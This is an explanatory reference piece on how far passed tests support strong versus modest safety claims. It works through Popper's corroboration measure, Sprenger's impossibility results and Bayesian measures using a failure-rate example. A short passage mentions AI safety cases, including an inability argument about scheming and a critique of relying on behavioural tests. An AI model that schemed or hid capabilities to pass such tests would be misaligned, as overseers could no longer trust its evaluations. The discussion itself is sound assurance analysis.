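# Strong and modest safety claims, and how far passed tests support each

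## What makes one safety claim stronger than another

A safety claim is a statement about how a system will behave in use. One example is that the software in a nuclear plant will shut the reactor down whenever it must, and another is that an AI model will not help a user break into a bank's computers. Engineers and regulators judge many such claims by running the system through a long series of trials and checking each one for a particular failure. A trial in which that failure does not occur is a passed test. Even if the system passes every test, someone still has to decide how much to claim.

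Suppose a system has completed 1,000 trials without a failure. Its maker could cite this record for a modest claim, that the system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, or for a bold one, that it never fails. The bold claim is stronger because it rules out more. A single failure in the trials would have refuted it, whereas one failure or even two would not have refuted the modest claim, so the bold claim was at greater risk of refutation. Yet it can never be more probable than the modest claim, because whenever it is true the modest claim is true as well. Its strength explains both the greater risk and the lower probability. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1930s about whether to judge a claim that has passed its tests by the risk of refutation or by its probability.

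### Entailment and content

Claim A entails claim B when B must be true if A is. "Never fails" entails "fails at most once in 10,000 uses", which entails "fails at most once in 1,000 uses". The reverse does not hold, since a system that fails once in 5,000 uses satisfies the last claim but not the other two. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper called one statement logically stronger than another when it entails the other but is not entailed by it. He tied strength to content, which increases with how much a statement rules out. The possible observations that would contradict a statement are its "potential falsifiers", and as a rule the stronger of two empirical statements has all the potential falsifiers of the weaker one and more. "The system will either fail or not fail" rules out nothing, so it has no content and no test could contradict it.

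A single failure contradicts "never fails", but it does not strictly contradict a claim that allows any failure rate above zero, since a system that fails once in a million uses may fail on its first use. Such claims can still be ranked by strength when one implies another. "At most 1 failure in 10,000 uses" is stronger than "at most 1 in 1,000" because any system that meets the first limit also meets the second. Claims about one system that can be ranked this way are called graded claims.

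Safety engineers have worked with graded claims for decades. The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into "safety integrity levels", or SILs, by their probability of failing when needed. SIL 2 means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and SIL 1 means one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The bands don't overlap, but any system that is "SIL 2 or better" is also "SIL 1 or better". *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an assessor who thinks a system's most likely failure probability is 0.003, well inside SIL 2, but who is very unsure of it. The assessor has about 67% confidence in "SIL 2 or better" and 99.9% in "SIL 1 or better". The extra confidence comes entirely from making a weaker claim about the same system on the same evidence.

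Evidence can narrow such a gap but never reverse it, for a reason that fits on one line:

P(modest claim) = P(bold claim) + P(modest claim true, bold claim false)

The last term cannot be negative before or after the tests, whatever their results. This also explains why engineers often weaken their claims. Strigini (2025), speaking at a workshop on dependable computing, pointed out that writing out the probabilistic argument for a claim can show that the claim is outlandish, while a similar claim may turn out to be provable, usually after someone has made it "more modest" and found evidence for it. In his example, from the 1980s, his colleague Bev Littlewood began to question Airbus's sales claim that its electronic flight controls had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight.

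### Four ways to strengthen a claim

Real safety claims specify more than a rate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system is an AI model open to anyone with a free online account, and the objective is that its probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. A developer could make a stronger claim by lowering that figure, including more kinds of use, or covering a decade instead of a year. The developer could also strengthen the claim by saying that the model *cannot* cause such events instead of that it *does not*.

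Widening the conditions a safety claim covers makes it more universal, in Popper's terms, and lowering the failure rate it allows makes it more precise. Popper illustrated the difference with an example from astronomy. "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" is more universal than "all orbits of planets are circles", because planets are only some of the heavenly bodies. It is more precise than "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. It entails both weaker laws, but neither of them entails the other. Similarly, "never fails in office work" and "fails at most once in 1,000 uses of any kind" are both weaker than "never fails in any use", but logic alone does not determine which of the two is stronger.

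A failure rate averaged over wide conditions may not hold in a narrower part of them, so widening the conditions does not necessarily make a claim about the rate stronger. Suppose one use in 100 comes from somebody trying to provoke the failure, who succeeds one time in 20, and the system never fails for anyone else. The overall rate is 1 in 2,000, so "at most once in 1,000 uses" is true over all uses, but the rate among hostile users is 50 times that limit. A developer who wants the stronger claim has to assert the rate for each kind of use separately. "Never fails" avoids this problem, because an average rate of zero rules out failures in any kind of use that has a real chance of occurring. The mix of uses also matters when estimating a rate from tests. According to Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, the main problem with statistical testing is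 that the estimate is only as good as the match between test inputs and operational inputs, which is hard to judge.

A safety claim about a long period entails the same claim about any shorter period within it, and can be much stronger. If each use fails with probability θ, independently of the others, the probability of getting through T uses without a failure is (1 − θ)^T. Bertolino and Strigini apply this formula to a protection system in a nuclear plant that has to act twice a year for 30 years, or 60 times in all. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives it a 94% chance of never failing in that time. For flight-critical equipment on a fleet of 400 airliners, they count 3.6 million flights over the life of the type. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10 million gives only about a 70% chance that the failure never occurs in the fleet. For a critical system in a million cars that will make three billion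 trips in total, a rate of 1 in a billion gives a 5% chance of no failures.

A program with no fault that could cause the failure has a failure rate of zero, however long it runs. If the probability that a program is fault-free is 0.9, the probability of a lifetime without that failure is at least 0.9, whether the program runs in the reactor, the fleet or the million cars. Bertolino and Strigini therefore think it may be worth reasoning about the absence of faults when the required period is very long, even though fault-freeness is a bold claim.

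A claim that something cannot happen is stronger than a claim that it does not happen. Popper illustrated this with the moa, a huge extinct bird of New Zealand. Suppose that a moa could have lived sixty years or more in good conditions, but a virus killed every one before it reached fifty. "All moas die before the age of fifty" is then true, but "No moa can live past fifty" is false, because a moa without the virus could have done so. Taking up a criticism by the philosopher William Kneale, Popper concluded that a law of nature is logically stronger than the plain universal statement it entails, because the law also covers what would happen in other circumstances. He added that the way to test a claim that something is impossible is to try to make it happen.

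AI developers sometimes argue that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. Each passed test in such a case records something the system did not do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects to a developer's relying almost exclusively on behavioural tests to show that a capability is absent.

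"Cannot" has a weaker and a stronger meaning. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) uses the weaker one, in which an agent is unable to bring about an outcome if it has no way to guarantee it regardless of what others do. The outcome may still happen if others help bring it about, so the paper warns against reading inability as a complete guarantee of safety. For example, an AI model that cannot force a break-in might still contribute to one. In this weaker sense, "cannot" does not imply "does not". "Cannot" therefore strengthens a safety claim only if it rules out the harm whatever others do.

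### A running example

In this example, a system's failure rate has one of four values. Before any testing, an assessor gives each value a probability, called its prior probability. The priors below are illustrative and lean pessimistic. The last column gives the probability of passing 1,000 tests without a failure at each rate.

| Failure rate | Prior probability | Probability of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
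| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.905 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.368 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 0.00004 |

The prior for each graded claim is the sum of the priors for the failure rates it allows. "Never fails" allows only a rate of zero and has a prior of 0.1. "At most 1 in 10,000" allows the two lowest rates and has a prior of 0.3, "at most 1 in 1,000" has 0.6, and "at most 1 in 100" has 1, because the example assumes that no other rate is possible. Bloomfield and colleagues defend giving exactly zero its own probability. They argue that an expert can have reasons for thinking a system is perfect that are not reasons for thinking it has faults with vanishingly small effects, so the expert can give a real chance to a failure rate of zero and almost none to a rate of one in ten billion.

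The last column follows from the formula for a clean run. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, each trial has a 0.99 chance of a pass. The trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another, so their probabilities multiply. The probability of 1,000 passes is therefore 0.99^1000, which is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000. The same calculation gives about 0.368 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 0.905 for 1 in 10,000. A perfect system is certain to pass every trial. A clean record is thus very unlikely if the true rate is 1 in 100, but nearly as likely at 1 in 10,000 as with a perfect system.

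Statisticians use the *likelihood* of a hypothesis to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is different from the probability that the hypothesis is true. The figure 0.905 does not mean that the system has a 90.5% chance of having a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The four likelihoods add up to more than 2, while the probabilities of four mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1. A graded claim such as "at most 1 in 1,000" has no single likelihood until someone decides how to weight the rates it allows, because the probability of the record could be 1, 0.905 or 0.368 depending on which rate is the true one. The priors supply such weights, but some philosophers are unwilling to use them.

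Bayes' rule turns priors and likelihoods into probabilities that take account of the evidence, the posterior probabilities:

P(rate given record) = P(rate) × P(record given rate) / P(record)

The denominator is the probability that the assessor should have given to a clean record before the tests. It is the average of the four likelihoods, weighted by the priors, which is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.4 × 0.00004, or about 0.391. A clean record raises the probability of any rate whose likelihood is above that average and lowers the probability of the others. Here it raises the probability of zero and 1 in 10,000, slightly lowers that of 1 in 1,000 and almost eliminates 1 in 100. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that failure-free experience cuts off the tail of high failure rates because the assessor multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance of passing every test at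 that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one.

### What "better supported" can mean

This does not yet settle which graded claim the 1,000 passes support better, because "support" can mean several different things. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, considers it a major philosophical challenge to say how far a result that fails to refute a hypothesis corroborates it or gives a reason to accept it. In engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence in a safety claim from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, dialectical examination (arguing against the case) and the risks that remain.

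One claim may be better supported than another because it is more probable given the evidence, which the encyclopedia entry *Confirmation Theory* calls absolute confirmation, or because the evidence raised its probability more, whatever the starting point, which is incremental confirmation. The entry notes that theorists have sometimes confused the two. Under Carl Hempel's principle, evidence for a claim is also evidence for everything the claim entails. This holds for absolute confirmation but can fail for incremental confirmation, so the confusion matters for graded claims.

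A claim may also have passed a more severe test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Popper used the term corroboration for an appraisal of how well a claim has stood up to tests, given how testable it is and how severe the tests were. Finally, a claim may be closer to the whole truth, whether or not it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates this with the solar system, which has eight planets. The claim "there are nine planets" is false, but much nearer the truth than "there are nine billion".

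## Popper's position: a bolder claim can be better corroborated

Popper wrote that science looks for high informative content that experience backs up well. He thought probability was the wrong aim because a hypothesis may be very probable simply because it has hardly any content, so the best way to end up with a probable claim is to claim very little. In the running example, "at most 1 in 100" is certain before anyone runs a test.

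Popper held that a claim's content, improbability and testability rise together, because a claim that rules out more is less likely to be true and can be refuted by more possible results. He measured the content of a claim h by the probability that it is false, 1 − P(h). In the running example, "never fails" has a content of 0.9, "at most 1 in 10,000" has 0.7, "at most 1 in 1,000" has 0.4, and "at most 1 in 100" has 0. He used the same number as the highest degree of corroboration a claim could reach, so a bold claim that keeps passing its tests can become better corroborated than a modest claim ever could.

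### Why corroboration is not a probability

Popper chose the word "corroboration" because it left open whether passing tests makes a hypothesis more probable. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap translated Popper's German term as "degree of confirmation" and then used that phrase for a kind of probability. In three notes published between 1954 and 1958, which he reprinted as an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that degree of corroboration could not be a probability.

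One of Popper's arguments uses a fair die. Suppose someone learns that the next throw will be an even number. The probability of "six" rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of "not six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The information supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable. Anyone who equates support with probability given the evidence has to say that the information supports "not six" more strongly than "six", even though it made "not six" less likely.

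This is a good argument against equating support with final probability, but it doesn't separate support from probability entirely, and Popper didn't think it did. He described how strongly evidence supports a claim as essentially a measure of how much the evidence changes the claim's probability. Philosophers who distinguish incremental from absolute confirmation can accept the whole example.

His "paradox of ideal evidence" goes further, challenging the idea that probability measures how rational a belief is in light of the evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. After a million tosses, almost exactly half of them heads, that probability is still 1/2, so by this measure the tosses made no difference. For Popper, the tosses are evidence about a different statement, the hypothesis that the coin's chance of heads is 1/2, and what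 matters is how well that hypothesis has stood up. A probabilist can answer by assigning probabilities to the coin's possible chances of heads, as the running example does with failure rates. The million tosses then concentrate nearly all the probability on chances close to 1/2, even though the forecast for the next toss stays the same.

### Only attempts at refutation count

No number of passes corroborates a claim unless the testers were trying to refute it. Popper insisted on "the severest tests we have been able to design" and pointed out how easy it is to select statistical evidence that favours a hypothesis. If a developer tries 1,000 inputs because they look harmless, the clean record corroborates none of the graded claims, whatever value a formula gives. Popper admitted that no formalism can express how sincerely someone tried to refute a claim. He added that his opponents also rely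 on an informal requirement, because anyone who wants the probability of a hypothesis has to take all the relevant observations into account, and no formula can enforce that either.

Repeating an old test is a poor way of trying to refute a claim. In a footnote to the first of the notes, Popper sketched a variant of his measure that leaves out any result that would follow from generalising an earlier one, so a thousand repetitions of the same trial would count once. He later preferred to keep the formula simple and restrict when people may use it. The variant would be hard to apply to a claim about a failure rate, because testers can hardly assess such a claim without many trials of the same kind.

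Claims about rates caused him another difficulty. No record strictly contradicts "at most 1 in 1,000", whereas a single failure contradicts "never fails". Popper held that no record can corroborate a claim about a rate either until scientists adopt a rule for treating it as refuted. For example, testers might agree beforehand to count four or more failures in 1,000 trials as a refutation, because the chance of that many is about 2% if the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000.

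Even after severe tests, a degree of corroboration is a report on the past. Sprenger quotes a later definition in which Popper called it an "evaluating report of past performance" and added that it is essentially comparative. Popper's reason for limiting it to the past goes back to his argument against induction in the 1930s. Suppose a physicist calls a theory probable, meaning that it will probably go on succeeding. That statement goes beyond the observations, just as the theory does. If the physicist asserts it as true, it needs a justification that the observations can't give. If the physicist calls it merely probable, that is a new statement that needs justification in the same way. A report that a theory has passed certain tests doesn't start this regress, because it contains no forecast.

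Popper did allow corroboration to guide choices. He advised scientists to keep the most improbable surviving theory, which they can test most severely, and to accept it only as the one that most deserves further criticism. Whether an operator may also rely on a well-corroborated safety claim is a separate question, covered near the end of this reference.

### The measure C

Popper began with a measure of how well a claim h explains a result e:

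E = (P(e|h) − P(e)) / (P(e|h) + P(e))

Here P(e|h) is the probability of the result if the claim is true, and P(e) is its probability on background knowledge alone. Popper later used the same expression for the severity of a test. A test is severe if its result is much more probable if the claim is true than on background knowledge alone. If everyone expected a pass anyway, P(e) is close to 1 and the severity is close to zero. The formula captures part of the requirement that testers look for trouble.

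Popper showed why both probabilities matter with two reports about a coin. The first puts the share of heads within 0.00135 of a half in a million tosses, and the second puts it within 0.135 of a half in a hundred tosses. If the coin is fair, each report has a probability of about 0.993. But the second, vaguer report would also have been fairly likely with many other coins, so its E is only 0.76, compared with 0.995 for the first.

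Corroboration adds one term to the denominator:

C = (P(e|h) − P(e)) / (P(e|h) + P(e) − P(e|h)P(h))

The numerator determines the sign of C, which is positive if the claim makes the result more probable, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the result less probable. The first two terms of the denominator put C on a fixed scale. If the result refutes the claim, P(e|h) is zero and C is −1.

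The last term, P(e|h)P(h), is the probability that the claim is true and the result occurs. Subtracting it from the denominator raises a positive C more for claims that were more probable to begin with. Popper wanted this term, although the measure is meant to favour content, because E stays the same when someone adds an untested and irrelevant statement to a claim that already entails the result. He thought the longer claim should not always be as well corroborated as the original. The logician Charles Hamblin proposed using the logarithm of P(e|h)/P(e), which Popper liked as a measure of explanatory power but rejected as a measure of corroboration for the same reason.

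The ceiling of 1 − P(h) is easier to see after rewriting C with Bayes' rule:

C = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (P(h|e) + P(h) − P(h|e)P(h))

For a given prior P(h), corroboration C rises with the posterior probability P(h|e). It reaches its maximum, 1 − P(h), when the evidence makes the claim certain. This maximum is lower for claims that were more probable at the outset. In the running example, "at most 1 in 100" has a prior of 1, so its corroboration is zero however many tests the system passes.

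### The running example

The table applies C to the other graded claims. It assumes that the trials were sincere attempts to make the system fail.

| Claim | Prior probability | C after 10 passes | C after 1,000 passes | C after 100,000 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.471 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.521 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

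After 10 passes, the most modest of these claims is slightly better corroborated than the others, but after 100,000 the order is reversed. "Never fails" overtakes "at most 1 in 1,000" after about 570 passes and "at most 1 in 10,000" after about 5,200.

Ten passes provide very little evidence, because even a system that fails once in 100 uses has a 90% chance of producing them. The probability of ten passes is 1 under "never fails", 0.999 under "at most 1 in 10,000" and 0.995 under "at most 1 in 1,000". These differences are so small that the last term of the denominator determines the ranking, and it raises the scores of claims with higher priors more. Popper's severity measure E lacks that term, so "never fails" scores highest on it from the start, though only narrowly, with 0.021 against 0.018 for "at most 1 in 1,000".

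As passes accumulate, the probability of the record comes to differ widely between the claims. A clean run of 100,000 is certain if "never fails" is true. Its probability is only about 1/3 under "at most 1 in 10,000" and 1/6 under "at most 1 in 1,000", because both claims allow failure rates at which a run that long would almost certainly contain a failure. The corroboration of each modest claim has a ceiling, which "at most 1 in 1,000" reaches by about the thousandth pass.

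A single failure lowers C more for a bolder claim. If the system fails once in 1,000 trials, C is −1 for "never fails", −0.400 for "at most 1 in 10,000", and 0.399 for "at most 1 in 1,000". The last figure is almost exactly what it would have been with no failures.

The lead of "never fails" at 100,000 passes depends on the assumption that no failure rate lies between zero and 1 in 10,000. Suppose the assessor splits the prior of 0.1 equally between a rate of zero and a rate of 1 in 10 million. After 100,000 passes, "never fails" then has a C of 0.858, while "at most 1 in 10 million" has 0.900. The slightly weaker claim scores higher because 100,000 passes are almost equally likely under either rate. For the same reason, "at most 1 in 10,000" leads at 1,000 passes in the original table. C favours a bold claim over a slightly weaker one only after enough tests to have a reasonable chance of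 revealing a difference between them.

### Claims with a probability of zero

In the running example, "never fails" has a prior of 0.1. Popper would have given any universal law a probability of zero. A law covers infinitely many cases, and if each case independently has a fixed probability below 1 of fitting the law, the probability that they all fit is zero.

Popper's second argument turned an idea of Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys against them. They noticed that infinitely many competing theories can all have positive probabilities if the probabilities shrink fast enough, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They proposed giving the higher probabilities to simpler theories, meaning those with fewer adjustable quantities. Popper replied that a theory with fewer adjustable quantities is easier to refute, so it has more content and can't be more probable. But if all the probabilities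 are positive, some theory with many adjustable quantities will always get a lower probability than some theory with few. He concluded that each of these theories must have a probability of zero.

Neither argument is compelling for a safety claim. The independence assumption rules out learning from experience from the start, because it makes the chance of passing the next trial the same after a thousand passes as before them. In the running example, each pass raises the probability of the next one because it makes high failure rates less likely. Entailment makes a simpler theory less probable only when it is a special case of the more complicated one, as a circle is of an ellipse. Bloomfield and his co-authors also gave reasons for putting some probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. Wrinch and Jeffreys reasoned in the opposite direction. They thought that empirical knowledge is possible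 only if evidence can raise the probability of a law, and inferred that some laws start with a probability above zero.

If Popper was right that laws have a probability of zero, no finite evidence can raise it, so probability can't measure progress in testing them. C can still rise, because when P(h) is zero the last term of the denominator vanishes and C equals E, which can be anything up to 1. This requires P(e|h) to have a value even when P(h) is zero. The usual definition of P(e|h) fails there because it divides by P(h), and Popper worked out his own axioms for probability partly to avoid this problem. If a law has passed n severe tests, and every possible number of passes was equally probable beforehand, C is n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 after 10 passes and 0.998 after 1,000.

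The 0.83 is far above the 0.022 for "never fails" after 10 passes in the running example. Almost all of the gap comes from the probability of 10 straight passes on background knowledge, which is 1/11 in Popper's calculation and 0.959 for the assessor in the running example. The prior of zero contributes almost nothing. Ten trials that would be a severe test for someone with no idea what to expect are therefore hardly a test for someone who already knew that failures were rare.

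A prior of zero also makes C insensitive to differences in content. If "never fails in office work" and "never fails in any use" both have zero probability, a clean record from an office gives them the same C. Popper wanted to rank Einstein's theory of gravitation above Newton's even if both had zero probability, so he argued that Einstein's explains more of the evidence. Its greater content matters in this comparison because observations matched some of that content.

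### Sprenger's objection

Sprenger noticed that this is true of C in general. When P(e|h) and P(e) are fixed, C rises with the claim's prior probability. If a result has a probability of 0.9 given each of two claims and 0.4 given background knowledge, a claim with a prior of 0.1 gets a C of 0.41, and one with a prior of 0.4 gets 0.53. The bolder claim has more content and accounts for the result equally well, but it is less corroborated. More content does not by itself raise C, contrary to what Popper said he wanted.

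The reversal in the running example is compatible with this, because P(e|h) is not fixed there. "Never fails" overtakes its rivals, despite its low prior, because it makes the clean record more probable than they do. The ceilings have the same explanation. When the evidence makes a claim certain, P(e|h) equals P(e) divided by P(h), so of two such claims, the one with the higher prior must have made the evidence less probable. C is higher for a bolder claim only if its extra content made the observed result more likely.

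Sprenger also cites José Díez, who in 2011 accused Popper of a strong inductivism at odds with his own principles. The formula partly supports the charge. When two claims both entail the result, P(e|h) is 1 for each, and C ranks them by their priors. By Bayes' rule, each posterior is then the prior divided by P(e), so probability ranks them the same way. Popper's philosophy of science is mostly about such cases. A defender can reply that the agreement ends where claims don't all entail the evidence. Among the graded claims, only "never fails" entails a clean run, and after 100,000 passes C ranks it first although it can't be more probable than the others. Popper answered such critics by saying that C measures corroboration only when the evidence comes from sincere attempts at refutation. This limits when the formula can be used but doesn't change how it ranks claims.

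Sprenger proved that no other formula of this general kind can help. He assumes that corroboration depends only on P(e|h), P(e) and P(h), a condition he calls Formality, and shows that two sets of attractive requirements are inconsistent.

One requirement, the Weak Law of Likelihood, applies to claims that can't both be true. Claim A must be better corroborated than claim B if the result is at least as probable given A as given B, and no more probable if A is false than if B is false, provided the probabilities differ in at least one of these comparisons. The other requirement, Weak Informativity, is only that corroboration should not always rise with a claim's prior probability. There must be at least one case in which two claims raise the result's probability above its value on background knowledge, to the same level, and the claim with the lower prior is corroborated at least as well as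 the other.

The proof compares how probable the result is when each claim is false. Let A have a prior of 0.3 and B a prior of 0.1, and let the result have a probability of 0.9 on each of them and 0.2 if neither is true. If B is false, A may still be true, and A makes the result likely. If A is false, only B, which is less probable, can make the result likely. The result therefore has a probability of 0.43 if B is false and 0.30 if A is false. The Weak Law of Likelihood then favors A over B, and the same reasoning works for any such pair. By Formality, the same holds for every other pair of claims with the same three probabilities, including graded claims, which can be true together, so the bolder claim never does as well.

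Sprenger's second result does not use the Weak Law of Likelihood. It assumes instead that completely irrelevant data should leave corroboration unchanged. In his example, a scientist testing whether a high pitch makes voices easier to recognise also notes which days of the week the laboratory is busy, and these notes should not affect the verdict on the hypothesis. The result also assumes that adding an irrelevant statement to a claim that entails the result of a test must not raise the claim's corroboration. Together with Formality, these conditions rule out Strong Informativity, which requires at least one case where the bolder of two claims is strictly better corroborated although both make the test result equally probable.

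Here the proof rescales the probabilities. Irrelevant data with a probability of, say, 1/2 halve both P(e|h) and P(e) but must leave C unchanged, so C can depend only on the ratio of the two. Every case is therefore equivalent to one in which the claim entails the result. In such a case, adding irrelevant content to the claim only lowers its prior. Since that addition can't raise C, a lower prior can never raise it.

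Popper wrote that the exact form of his measure was unimportant, but that his list of requirements might matter, as might the fact that one measure could meet them all. Sprenger derived the two conditions about irrelevance, and the Weak Law of Likelihood for claims with equal priors, from that list. The list is consistent, because C satisfies it, but it conflicts with the informal idea that content should count in a claim's favour, which was Popper's reason for wanting a measure other than probability.

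Sprenger considers four responses. Dropping one of the conditions seems arbitrary to him, since each has a good reason behind it, and without the one about content, nothing would distinguish corroboration from ordinary evidential support. Splitting corroboration into several concepts would require saying what those concepts are. Giving up on corroboration would leave scientists unable to say what it means when a test fails to refute a hypothesis. He prefers to give up Formality and compare a claim with its best-performing rival instead of with all its alternatives combined. He argues that if a coin lands heads in 53% of tosses, the verdict on "the chance is one half" should not depend on how badly a chance of 1% fits that result. He leaves developing such a measure to later work.

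This proposal could rank the bold claim below the modest ones. One simple way to carry it out is to divide the probability of the record on a claim by its probability on the best rival that the claim excludes. After 1,000 passes, the best rival to "never fails" is a rate of 1 in 10,000, at which a clean record has a probability of 0.905, so the ratio is only 1.1. For "at most 1 in 10,000" the ratio is about 2.5. The only rival to "at most 1 in 1,000" is a rate of 1 in 100, and the ratio is about 15,000. More passes raise all the ratios, but the modest claims keep the higher ones, because they exclude only the higher failure rates, at which a clean record is least probable. Popper's ranking in favour of the bold claim thus depends on averaging over the alternatives, the step that Sprenger suggests abandoning.

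### The Big Test

Rowbottom (2008), in *The big test of corroboration*, points out that if only the severest tests corroborate a claim, testers need to know which test is the severest. Rowbottom answers that the severest test of any hypothesis is to perform every possible test of it, on a suitable reading of "possible". Popper's demand for the severest tests would then require performing all of them, which nobody can do.

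In the running example, before any testing, the assessor gives 10 passes in a row a probability of 0.959, 1,000 passes 0.391 and 10,000 passes 0.174. Each added test makes an unbroken run of passes less probable on background knowledge, and so makes the series a more severe test of "never fails". A tester who stops at any point could therefore have run a more severe test by continuing.

Popper's wording offers a solution, since he asked for the severest tests that people had been able to design, and nobody has designed a test that consists of all tests. C also comes in degrees, so a claim can gain some corroboration from a less severe test. But Rowbottom uses a passage in Popper's book to show an awkward consequence of tying the standard to the tests people have designed. On this "discontinuous" reading, a theory stops having any degree of corroboration as soon as someone devises a new severe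 test that nobody has yet carried out. A system with 100,000 clean trials would lose its corroboration when an engineer thought of a promising new way to make it fail, and would have none until someone tried it.

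## The probabilist position: the modest claim is never less probable

Probabilists hold that a claim is well supported when it is probable given all the evidence. A claim's probability does not drop to zero when an engineer thinks of a new test. After 1,000 passes in the running example, Bayes' rule gives "never fails" a probability of 0.256, "at most 1 in 10,000" a probability of 0.718 and "at most 1 in 1,000" a probability of 0.99996. On this view, the record supports the most modest of these claims best, and no other record could have made "never fails" more probable than that claim.

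### Why no evidence can reverse the order

When one claim entails another, the weaker claim's probability equals the stronger claim's plus the probability that only the weaker one is true. That added probability cannot be negative, so no evidence can make the weaker claim less probable than the stronger one. In the example, the weaker claim's probability is 0.718, which is the stronger claim's 0.256 plus the 0.462 probability that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. After 100,000 passes, the added probability is below 0.0001 and the two claims are almost equally probable.

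The modest claim is at least as probable as the strong one, whatever the priors. Anyone who gave the strong claim a higher probability would pay more for a bet that wins only if the system never fails than for a bet that also wins if it fails very rarely.

Popper accepted this and concluded that science should aim at something other than probability. A probabilist therefore needs a reason to equate support with final probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives three conditions on a measure of support, and any measure that meets all three ranks claims by their final probability. First, the measure may depend only on the probabilities of the claim, of the evidence and of both together. Second, of two pieces of evidence, the one that leaves a given claim more probable must support it more. Third, two claims that are equivalent given the evidence must get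 equal support.

The argument depends mainly on the condition about equivalent claims, which has some appeal. Once a system has passed its tests, "never fails" and "never fails after the tests" are either both true or both false, so an operator has little use for a measure that gives them different values.

Probabilities also yield forecasts, whereas Popper deliberately defined corroboration so that it does not. In the running example, the assessor starts by giving a run of 1,000 clean uses a probability of 0.391. After 1,000 passed tests, the assessor's probability that the next 1,000 uses will be clean is 0.778. An operator deciding whether to switch the system on needs such a forecast.

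The probabilist position is weakest in its choice of prior. Carnap hoped to derive initial probabilities from logic alone, but many philosophers now think that project faces insurmountable difficulties. Without such a derivation, two assessors can disagree about the same test record. Suppose one of them starts with a probability of 0.05 for "at most 1 in 10,000" instead of 0.3, but otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of the failure rates the same. After 1,000 passes, that assessor gives the claim a probability of only 0.24 and still thinks it is probably false.

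### What Carnap and Popper were measuring

Carnap eventually distinguished absolute confirmation, which he called *firmness*, from incremental confirmation, which he called an increase in firmness. The 1,000 passes raise the probability of "never fails" from 0.1 to 0.256, increasing its firmness, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

Carnap had defined his "degree of confirmation" as the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, so Popper's example of the die did not refute him. The dispute was partly a misunderstanding, because Carnap was asking how far to believe a hypothesis, while Popper took him to be asking how much the evidence had strengthened it.

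Carnap and Popper still had a substantive disagreement. Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and Popper thought this was the wrong aim for science. The distinction also didn't settle how to use the word "confirmed". The statistician I. J. Good insisted that nobody should call a claim confirmed when the evidence has lowered its probability, even if the probability is still close to 1.

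### Three measures and three orders

A probabilist can calculate how much the tests support a claim in several ways. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, list the most common. The difference measure subtracts the claim's prior probability from its posterior probability. The ratio measure divides the posterior by the prior. The likelihood-ratio measure divides the probability of the test results if the claim is true by their probability if it is false.

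| Claim | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio, claim to denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.156 | 2.56 | 3.1 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.718 | 0.418 | 2.39 | 5.9 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.99996 | 0.400 | 1.67 | 15,000 |

Each measure ranks the claims in a different order, with a different claim first, so anyone who asks which claim the tests support most has to say which measure they mean.

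The difference measure scores a claim by how much probability the tests added to it. Weakening a claim to allow another failure rate raises the score if the tests made that rate more probable, and lowers it if they made that rate less probable. Weakening "never fails" to "at most 1 in 10,000" adds a rate whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.462, so the score rises to 0.418. Weakening it again to "at most 1 in 1,000" adds a rate whose probability fell from 0.3 to 0.282, so the score drops to 0.400.

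By Bayes' rule, the ratio measure equals P(e|h)/P(e), the probability of the record given the claim divided by the probability the assessor assigned to the record beforehand. It therefore ranks claims by how probable they made the evidence. "Never fails" comes first, at 1/0.391, or 2.56, because it made a clean record certain. The drawback is that no claim can score more than 1 divided by its prior. "At most 1 in 1,000" still comes last, even though the tests have all but proved it and its score is practically at its maximum of 1.67.

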